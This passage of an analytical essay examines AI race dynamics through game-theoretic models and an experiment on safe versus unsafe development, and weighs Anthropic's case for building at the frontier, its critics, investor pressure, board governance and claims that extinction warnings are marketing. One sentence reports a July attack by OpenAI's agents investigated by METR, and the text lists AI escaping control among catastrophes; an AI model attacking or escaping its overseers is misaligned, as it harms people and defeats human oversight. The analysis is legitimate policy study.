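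The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could then lose everything, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Suppose each player must commit to playing safe or unsafe throughout. With a maximum risk of 60%, a player can expect these payoffs:

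| Player's choice | Rival always plays safe | Rival always plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that mutual safe play becomes an equilibrium at a maximum risk of about 52%, while mutual unsafe play remains one up to about 92%. Between those figures, each player does best by matching the other, so players who agree about the danger could settle into either pattern, much like the two firms at 8%. Both players do better under mutual safe play than under mutual unsafe play once the risk reaches 13%, so between 13% and 52% they face a prisoner's dilemma.

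These thresholds depend on the players having only two strategies. If they can also copy each other's previous move, always playing safe is no longer an equilibrium. A rival can then make one unsafe move at the start, play safe afterwards, and win by half a step with little risk.

The study's main planned comparison, between the 60% and 90% groups, showed no difference. From the second round onward, both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. That gap is about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. In the two-strategy game, mutual safe play and mutual unsafe play are both equilibria at 60% and at 90%, which may help explain why the extra danger made so little difference. Participants' choices among six gambles, offered before the race to measure their appetite for risk, did not predict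 how they played.

Their rivals' behavior was a much better predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafe development as after a safe choice. This fits the idea that people race because others do, although both players' choices also depended on what had happened earlier in the game.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development is weaker, although the paper's title emphasizes this effect. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in an analysis that ignored players' first moves (p = 0.11). After a round in which the player had chosen unsafe development and the rival had not, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite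 direction. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory.

The danger in the experiment also fell only on the winner, so a nervous player could escape it by losing. Losing would not help if a disaster killed everyone. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) had studied a related race in which developers simply copy whichever strategy has been most successful, so they can race without having any opinion about the danger. If unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones and the prize for finishing first is very large, everyone would be better off developing safely once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, but unsafe development keeps spreading until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, as in the experiment, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues found the same result when all the racers shared the harm.

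In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models, which chose unsafe development in 17% to 83% of the first five rounds, depending on the model. They also tested how well another, smaller model understood the game. It could recall the rules but often lost track of the state of play, so a model's moves may not reflect a considered strategy.

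### Is racing a mistake even for the racer?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries harm themselves by racing. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma and change three of its payoffs. They lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war and AI escaping control. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival could catch up by stealing the leader's models or slow the leader down by sabotaging its data centers. They raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5, because countries could reduce these dangers by cooperating.

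| Country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Advocates of racing often say that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Many safety tests are also useful only if a developer can stop when a model fails them, and a developer in a race may feel unable to stop.

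With the new payoffs, a country should hold back if its rival does, but it should still race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part, but can each catch a hare alone. A country with these payoffs should hold back only if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same. That figure is only an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers. Their claim that racing is a mistake depends on their view that restraint by one country makes restraint by the other much more likely.

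If they are right, countries that race in pursuit of their own interests must be wrong about something. A country might be wrong about the danger, as people who doubt the warnings would expect. But it could also estimate the danger correctly and still race because it wrongly thought its rival would never hold back, expected too much from winning, or underestimated how well an agreement could work. A critic who shows that racing is irrational still has to show which mistake the racer is making.

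The critic would have a stronger case if a catastrophe were far worse than a rival's victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility but leave it out of their payoffs. If including it lowered, from 1 to −1, the payoff for both countries racing, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did, since even losing would be better than joining the race. Any country that understood its own interests and raced anyway must think that the danger is smaller, or defeat worse, than these revised payoffs assume.

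### How far the games apply to real companies

The percentages in these models come from invented inputs and are not estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic. The models all assume that safety slows developers down, so it is unsurprising that informed players cut corners in each of them. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that real companies cut corners for the same reason. The models also cannot show how many worried developers would keep racing.

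Some of the simplifications in Fudenberg and Koh's model probably make restraint look easier than it is. Its two firms agree on how dangerous AI is and how far safety research has progressed. Real companies disagree about both, so one might sincerely believe it was pacing while its rival thought it was racing. There are also more than two companies, in at least two countries, and an agreement between two of them is worth less if a third can overtake them.

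Other simplifications make restraint look harder. Most executives presumably care about more than profits, and companies can talk to one another, sign contracts and ask governments to enforce limits, none of which the participants in the experiment could do. The participants were also playing for a few pounds, so their choices are better evidence of how people respond to a competitor than of how a company's board would weigh human extinction.

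Outsiders can't see what a company expects its rivals to do, so they would learn more from watching one whose main rival had visibly slowed down and promised to stay slow as long as the company did too. In the example with cut-offs of 5% and 10%, a company that put the danger at 8% a year would do better to accept that offer. If it raced anyway, it would probably think the danger was lower or that its rival was secretly still racing.

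## Does making AI safe require building it at the frontier?

In the models of racing, safety slows a developer down. Some developers think a company can also make AI safer by competing. They argue that researchers need the strongest AI systems to learn how to control AI, that leading companies set standards that others copy, and that lawmakers listen to companies at the frontier. A developer that accepts these claims has more reason to race the more it fears AI.

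In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of the strategy, Anthropic wrote that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. Anthropic also wanted to see how safety methods change as models grow. It expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would need to work with them to show this convincingly. It admitted that such research might bring dangerous technology sooner. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but kept it for research, and began releasing Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

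In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei put more weight on influence. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can reduce it for the whole industry. Competition for staff and customers drives his "Race to the Top", and he also expects detailed public reports on risk to help society oversee the industry. Leading strengthens a company's influence, but he admits that it also speeds up the field.

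### Do safety researchers need the strongest models?

The best evidence would be an important discovery that researchers could not have made with weaker models, or with somebody else's. Anthropic has some evidence that weaker models would not have been enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 reply to a critic in which Amodei said that the company had adopted very strong biological safeguards after worrying results in trials of how much its models could help someone make a weapon. Researchers could not have got those results from a model too weak to help.

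Amodei's September essay, however, raises a problem for the 2023 argument. He explained that a slowdown made little sense then by likening work on the models of the time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, working at the frontier in 2023 taught researchers little about controlling the systems they most feared. The company would have to argue instead that it needed to build weak models then to build strong ones now. That may be true, since expertise and customers take time to acquire. But xAI started only in July 2023 and was prominent enough to sign the White House accord three years later, so a founder with enough money could have waited.

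Researchers can also do safety work on a strong model without owning it, as long as they have access to it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, published an investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators and plans to give them access similar to an employee's. If every developer did the same, safety researchers could study the strongest models without adding another competitor to the race.

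Outside evaluators would still depend on the companies' permission. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites another critic's complaint that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Karpf also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees sitting next to them will end up applying for jobs at the company. And outsiders can't decide how a company trains its next model. Anthropic made a version of this point in 2023, when it wrote that safety research isn't enough unless an organization knows how to build the results into real systems quickly.

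This is a good reason for worried people to work inside AI companies, but not necessarily to start one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to help decide how Claude should behave, thinks the company probably does more good than harm. But in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he also writes that he knows safety-focused people at institutions much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and that he thinks they are right to be there.

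Safety research can speed up the race. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anthropic counts it as safety research, but notes that its economic value has led others to ask whether it "really" was. A method that makes a model do what people want will usually make it easier to sell. The better such research goes, the more customers a developer can attract and the more money it has to build the next model.

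### Do rivals copy good practices?

To show that this works, Anthropic would need cases where a rival adopted one of its practices and would not have done so otherwise. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak complained that the essay never explained why other laboratories would pay attention to the company's safety work. Amodei's stories about recruits who tell rivals why they turned them down are one answer. They have some outside support. After Jan Leike left OpenAI for much the same job at Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that a commitment to safety might become increasingly important in the competition for staff.

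Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but thinks rivals could overestimate how much recruits care about a practice Anthropic is known for, since applicants may praise it to fit in.

Outside evaluators are a more specific case. In mid-September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to using them and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. About two weeks later came the White House accord, which includes outside evaluators. The order of events fits his account, but two weeks gave recruits very little time to change anyone's mind, and a summer of accidents had given every company reason to promise more oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also reports that the accord is voluntary. The accord would be better evidence for his account if the other signatories gave evaluators the same access to unfinished models that Anthropic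 has promised.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Because this concession comes from a critic, it may be stronger evidence than the company's own accounts.

But if companies copy the leader, they can also copy its weaker practices. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering in October, pointed out that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main safety policy with a weaker compliance framework, which has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility. Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Shaya Zarkesh, who left the company in 2026, attributes that change to competitive pressure.

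Other companies besides Anthropic also set examples. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its underlying models predict text, a rough measure of capability that laboratories usually keep secret. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) calls this "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. The figures could help companies agree on a common pace of development. He adds that OpenAI may also expect a pacing rule based on them to work in its favor.

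### What does a seat at the table buy?

A company's influence on policy reduces risk if it leads to stricter rules than legislators would otherwise have passed. Amodei's best example is SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. He says Anthropic played a key role in the law when supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company, and argued for a stronger version. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, adds in 80,000 Hours' *#226* that a frontier company can try out policies that regulators could later require of everyone. An outside group would find this hard to do.

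The companies have gained influence with the White House on less promising terms. The September accord left them to police themselves and expected them, in Basu's words, to "project optimism". If companies have to sound optimistic to keep their influence, the government loses some of the early warning that makes them worth consulting.

Anthropic's proposals have sometimes displeased people who share its worries. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic eventually wants in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that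 circulating a bill shows Congress what a company will settle for. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. If the critics helped cause that change, they influenced policy without building any AI.

Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Karpf similarly objects that all of Amodei's pacing proposals would benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring everyone to do the testing Anthropic already does. This is only weak evidence of bad faith, because a company that sincerely believed in testing would do it and recommend it.

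Nate Soares, who thinks the whole race should stop, sets a higher standard. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because one can build it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. By that standard, helping to pass a transparency law would not be nearly enough.

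### Running two races at once

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) mainly objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety. Its rivals respond to both races, so they become faster as well as more careful. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". He also thinks a company could set the same example while in second place or tied for the lead.

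In October, Amodei had replied to the point about second place, writing that he had learned repeatedly that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. In a footnote to the November essay, he accepts that these forces still work to some extent for a company that isn't leading. So the two men disagree mainly about how much influence a company loses by falling back and how much time that gives everyone else.

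An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if a careful company didn't exist. If the company leads, its example makes everyone's practices safer and cuts the risk by a fifth, but competition makes superintelligence arrive a year sooner. If it stays second, its example cuts the risk by only a tenth, but superintelligence arrives only three months sooner. The faster safety research is reducing the risk, the more the lost time increases it.

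| Reduction in risk from a year of safety research | Risk if the company leads | Risk if it stays second |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 25% | 21.3% | 19.3% |
| 50% | 32.0% | 21.4% |

The 17.8%, for example, is 20% × 0.8 ÷ 0.9. When safety research is slow, leading is best. When research cuts the risk by a quarter each year, the company should stay second, and when research halves the risk each year, the world would be safer without the company.

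Amodei's reason for pacing therefore strengthens Mowshowitz's objection. If another year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei now believes, speeding up the field does more harm than it did in 2023. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped it up significantly. He says the company has pushed the frontier forward and pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself. He says it has also helped Chinese developers through distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs.

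The calculation changes if a leading company can get everyone to slow down. If research halves the risk each year, and the leader's influence gives the world an extra year for research instead of taking one away, the risk falls to 8%. Amodei is now asking for such a slowdown, and Anthropic has delayed its own next big training run, but outsiders can't yet tell whether its rivals will follow.

### Why is the strategy hard to test from outside?

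A company that had no fear of AI and simply wanted to win would also build the strongest models, recruit the best staff and lobby legislators. It could explain all this in Anthropic's words. Karpf observes that nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally, since readers who trust him will find responsible leadership in it and readers who think he is a huckster will find more of the same. (Karpf himself thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but takes second place to his commercial ambitions.)

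Even people who agree that Anthropic is worried disagree about what it is doing. CA23 infers from the company's conduct that it means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use up its lead doing alignment research. Anthropic would then let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Amodei denies running that kind of race, but until the pause, his plan and the one CA23 describes could look much the same. CA23 also expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would make the pause nearly useless. Even if alignment research halved the risk each year, a month of it would only reduce a 20% risk to about 19%.

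Anthropic has also kept the same rationale while its conduct changed greatly. Zarkesh writes that the company was at first unsure whether to research capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advancing the frontier. Circumstances changed a great deal in those years, so each change of mind may have been sincere. But outsiders can't tell from the rationale what the company would refuse to do.

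Amodei's promise to stop if he came to think safe AI was impossible is the closest thing to a stated condition under which the case for building at the frontier would fail, but it is a weak test. Someone can believe safe AI is possible and still think the present race has a 40% chance of ending in disaster. Amodei also didn't specify an experimental result or deadline that would trigger the promise, and only he and his colleagues know what they believe. The promise also doesn't apply if safe AI is possible but Anthropic's participation makes it less likely.

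Anthropic went further in the 2023 essay. It said that in a "pessimistic" scenario, where nobody can control AI that is more capable than people, its job would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. In a slightly less hopeless case, it might have to help stop AI progress while safety research continued. It promised to act as though it might be in such a world until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. But it also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, in which case the evidence for stopping could come too late. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

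### Do builders' beliefs adjust to their work?

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to believe what suits one's interests or self-image. It differs from lying because the person sincerely holds the belief. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, sees something like it at Anthropic. He writes in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively.

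Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned in about August 2026. He writes that he didn't realize how much motivated reasoning he had been doing until he left. He says he found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. He thinks the work distorted what he believed about Anthropic's rivals, because the more charitably the company viewed them, the harder it became to justify its own speed. He doesn't say that the work made him less afraid of AI.

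A developer that wants to build AI can justify doing so with a slightly distorted view of its rivals, even if it still thinks the risk is high. Suppose it is 95% sure that others will build AI if it abstains, puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it takes part, and thinks its rivals would be equally careful and would put AI to equally good use. If catastrophe is worth 0, advanced AI without catastrophe is worth 1, and a world without advanced AI is worth 0.95, then abstaining is worth 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.8075. Building is worth only 0.80, so the developer should abstain. But if it thinks that leaving AI to its rivals would raise the risk to 21%, abstaining is worth 0.798 and it should build. If it instead thought its rivals were just as careful, it could justify building only by lowering its estimate of the risk from 20% to below 5%.

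Karnofsky's view of the industry may be an example of this, or may just be accurate. He said in 2025 that too many AI developers "don't believe in the risks" and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. If he is right, many observers are correct to infer from racing that a company doesn't believe in the risks, at least for companies other than his own. Zarkesh, however, saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. By September 2026, Altman and Amodei had both said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

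Zarkesh's account is limited evidence, because he is one person and has a motive to believe he was right to give up his job at Anthropic. Working at an AI company could make people more suspicious, but it could also make them less afraid, through their salaries and shares or from spending all day with colleagues who think alike. Carlsmith worried about this before he joined. He had already published his main views on AI, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with his colleagues and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. But he declined to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something.

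### Who chooses to build?

Even if working on AI changed nobody's beliefs, the people building it would probably be less worried than those who stay away, because worry deters people from joining. Philosophers call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead with something, whoever does so tends to be the person who most overestimates how well it will turn out.

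Suppose ten possible founders study the same evidence and honestly estimate the risk of catastrophe at 4%, 8%, 12%, 16%, 18%, 22%, 24%, 28%, 32% and 36%. The average is 20%. If each would build only at a risk below 15%, three build, and their average estimate is 8%, compared with 25% for the other seven. Now suppose all ten become convinced that others will build AI anyway, and so would accept any risk below 30%. Eight build, with an average estimate of 16.5%, compared with 34% for the two who abstain.

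In both cases the builders are less worried than the abstainers, and they underestimate the danger if the group's average is the best available guess. But in the second case most builders think there is at least a 16% chance of catastrophe. Learning that someone has chosen to build should lower our estimate of how worried they are, but how much depends on why people in their position build.

How worried Anthropic's staff seem also depends on whom they are compared with. Anthropic recruits people partly because they care about safety, so its staff may be less worried than safety researchers who refuse to work there but more worried than most engineers. When Carlsmith joined, he had the impression that he was substantially more worried about losing control of AI than the typical leader or staff member there. This suggests that less worried people are more likely to join, though he joined himself.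 He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology destroys humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in causing it. He also rejects the idea that AI's benefits justify the present risk, and thinks the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else is likely to build it. His colleagues could be much less worried than he is and still be very worried.

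## Does money explain both the racing and the warnings?

Carlsmith's colleagues also own shares in Anthropic, which have been publicly traded since November 2026. Many critics think money is enough to explain what the AI companies do. On this view, the companies race because it is profitable, and they talk about extinction for the same reason. Anyone who accepts both claims has little need to ask what the executives believe.

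### How capital pushes a worried company

On 18 November Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, at $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). The IPO was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

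OpenAI is still private. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had expected. By December it was seeking at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and planning to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had reportedly raised $11 billion at the lower valuation by early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

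Companies need such sums mainly for computing. A developer has to secure chips, electricity and data centers well before it can train a model, often through multi-year contracts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the registration statement Anthropic had to file before its listing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, it would take about twelve years for total revenue to equal the commitments, so they make sense only if revenue grows several times over.

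Investors cover the gap in the meantime. They are paying for profits from models that don't exist yet, so the price they offer depends on how good the latest model is and what they expect from the next one. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than in the previous quarter, which was slow growth by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a run of models that users disliked while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Prediction market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on the news, and he thinks the fall was that small only because traders already knew about the weaker models.

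Customers who can switch add to the pressure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers now bring in most of its revenue, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, and Anthropic competes for the same customers. Suppose a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue normally grows by 20% a quarter, but it delays a model over a safety concern and doesn't grow for three months. If it then resumes its usual growth, it takes in about $90 billion over the year instead of $108 billion, and less if customers leave for a rival while they wait.

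The same delay costs the staff money, because part of their pay is in shares. An employee who fears AI may still dislike a decision that halves their savings. A company whose share price stalls also has to offer more cash or lose staff. Karpf reports that Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that competitors have offered top engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

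A company that lists on a stock exchange has to report quarterly results and gains many new shareholders. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for individual investors, according to Revell. OpenAI already feels this pressure before listing, which would make a slowdown awkward to announce. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening.

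Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." But a worried chief executive who thinks his company must stay at the frontier needs the $81 billion as much as an unworried one does. Karpf's point would be stronger if Anthropic had no urgent use for the money. Anthropic could have paused for months without going bankrupt. It had raised $141 billion before the IPO and still had $131 billion, and it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz. But it couldn't easily have paid for its computing contracts, since even its cash and the IPO proceeds together cover only about a quarter of them.

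Investors also affect which founders outsiders observe. Suppose ten worried and ten unworried founders try to raise billions of dollars, and investors will fund only those who promise a better model every year. Nine of the unworried founders and six of the worried ones agree. All fifteen then race because they promised to. If an outsider knows that a company is one of the fifteen, the chance that its founder is unworried is 60%, and seeing the company race doesn't change that.

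### A company is not one believer

The company's conduct depends on what investors, directors, executives and staff each want and what each can prevent, though the discussion so far has treated it as having a single mind. Their combined decision can be odd even when everyone votes sincerely. Suppose three directors vote on whether to pause, and each votes to pause only if they think both that the danger is serious and that a pause would make AI safer.

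| Director | Is the danger serious? | Would a pause make AI safer? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Pause |
| Baker | Yes | No | Race |
| Clark | No | Yes | Race |

A majority of the board thinks the danger is serious and a majority thinks a pause would help, yet a majority votes to race. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An observer who treated the company as a single person would conclude that it doubted either the danger or the value of pausing, and either conclusion would be wrong about most of the board.

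In real companies, some people have more influence than others. Investors can refuse the next round of funding, and staff can leave. A chief executive who wants to pause also faces the replacement problem on a small scale, because the board may appoint someone who will carry on. A company's conduct therefore mostly reveals the beliefs of whoever can get their way.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an article about Altman in The New Yorker, which they discuss in *Lawfare Daily* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They reported that in 2017 Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as its policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on averting a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body akin to NATO. As Hedley remembers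 it, Brockman couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes the passage and says that Amodei led a pro-safety faction that usually lost to Brockman's pro-business one.

Brockman reportedly also had a plan for OpenAI to make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. OpenAI calls this account of the discussions "ridiculous", but former employees stand by it, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*.

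Hedley was recalling this almost a decade later, and he was on the side that lost. Even if he remembers every word correctly, Brockman's questions don't show that Brockman was unworried. Someone who thought OpenAI had to reach advanced AI before Google, for everyone's safety, would also want to know how to raise money and win. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI had no single view, and that its conduct in 2017 reflected which side won an internal argument.

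Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its shift away from its nonprofit origins has made more private correspondence public. In September 2017, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company and who would control it. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that they feared Musk wanted absolute control. They told Altman that they didn't understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimize, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. If colleagues who knew what Altman had said in private couldn't tell what he wanted, outsiders who rely on press releases are unlikely to do better.

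In his private notes from that period, which also came out in the case, Brockman asked what would get him to $1 billion. The notes show that he cared about money, but people can want a fortune and also fear a catastrophe. In a December 2018 email that OpenAI published in response to the suit, Musk, the most publicly frightened of the founders, told the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it" to matter next to Google. His demand for capital followed from his fear of Google, but a founder who was only greedy would have made the same demand.

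### Do public-benefit status and nonprofit control help?

Both companies have legal structures meant to limit investors' control. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success and even its survival. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Internal memos had accused him of, among other things, deceiving the board about safety procedures.

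Within hours, the investment firm Thrive suspended a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares. Thrive suggested the deal would go ahead only if Altman came back. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to set up a competing group for Altman and any staff who followed him. Most of the employees threatened to leave. Altman was back in less than five days, and three of the directors who had opposed him lost their seats.

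The board had full legal control throughout, but it could not keep staff or money from leaving. The case is an imperfect test, because the quarrel was about Altman's honesty and the board gave little explanation. A board that had announced a specific danger and asked for three months to deal with it might have kept more of the staff. Since a reorganization in October 2025, the nonprofit has appointed the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company and owned a large stake in it, initially about a quarter, so the nonprofit's own wealth now also rises with the company's valuation.

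Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets directors accept lower profits for safety but doesn't specify when they should. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they are the least likely to object that profits are too high. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty might lead some investors to discount the stock. Investors paid more than the planned price. Either they don't expect the duty to cost them much, or they expect enough growth to make up for it.

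Anthropic's voting rules probably matter more, because investors who dislike a slowdown cannot vote the founders out. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he thinks is there for good governance rather than AI safety.

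That ought to make Anthropic's conduct more informative about its founders than OpenAI's is about Altman, since the founders have fewer people to blame for it. They told investors in the filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise pace its development only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz finds that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning having AI take over the work of improving AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The founders have protected themselves from being outvoted, but they still need new capital, customers and staff, all of which will go elsewhere if the models fall behind.

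### The charge against the warnings

Commercial pressure can explain why a frightened executive keeps racing. Critics say it also explains why executives who aren't frightened would talk about extinction.

A warning may advertise the product. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders say their work could wipe out humanity, they mean that it is of the highest importance and demands unprecedented investment. A company that asks for hundreds of billions of dollars while most of its profits are still to come needs investors to believe it is building the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could wipe out humanity would fit that description. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that predictions of disaster bring the companies free newspaper coverage.

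Warnings may also draw attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Seymour makes this point too, and Marx thinks the environmental damage the companies cause is the greater threat. Legislators have limited time, so the hours they spend on superintelligence leave fewer for data centers or copyright. Executives also benefit from talking about a disaster in 2030 because nobody can sue over it yet. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the possibility of extinction a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else.

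Regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, is another possible motive for the warnings. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. If a safety rule cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic could cover it with about seven hours of its third-quarter revenue. A start-up with $100 million in the bank would have to spend half of it. A large company that supported the rule could therefore look responsible while driving out a smaller competitor.

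None of this requires a conspiracy. Each executive only has to notice that alarming interviews do no harm to the share price.

### Did the warnings come before the money?

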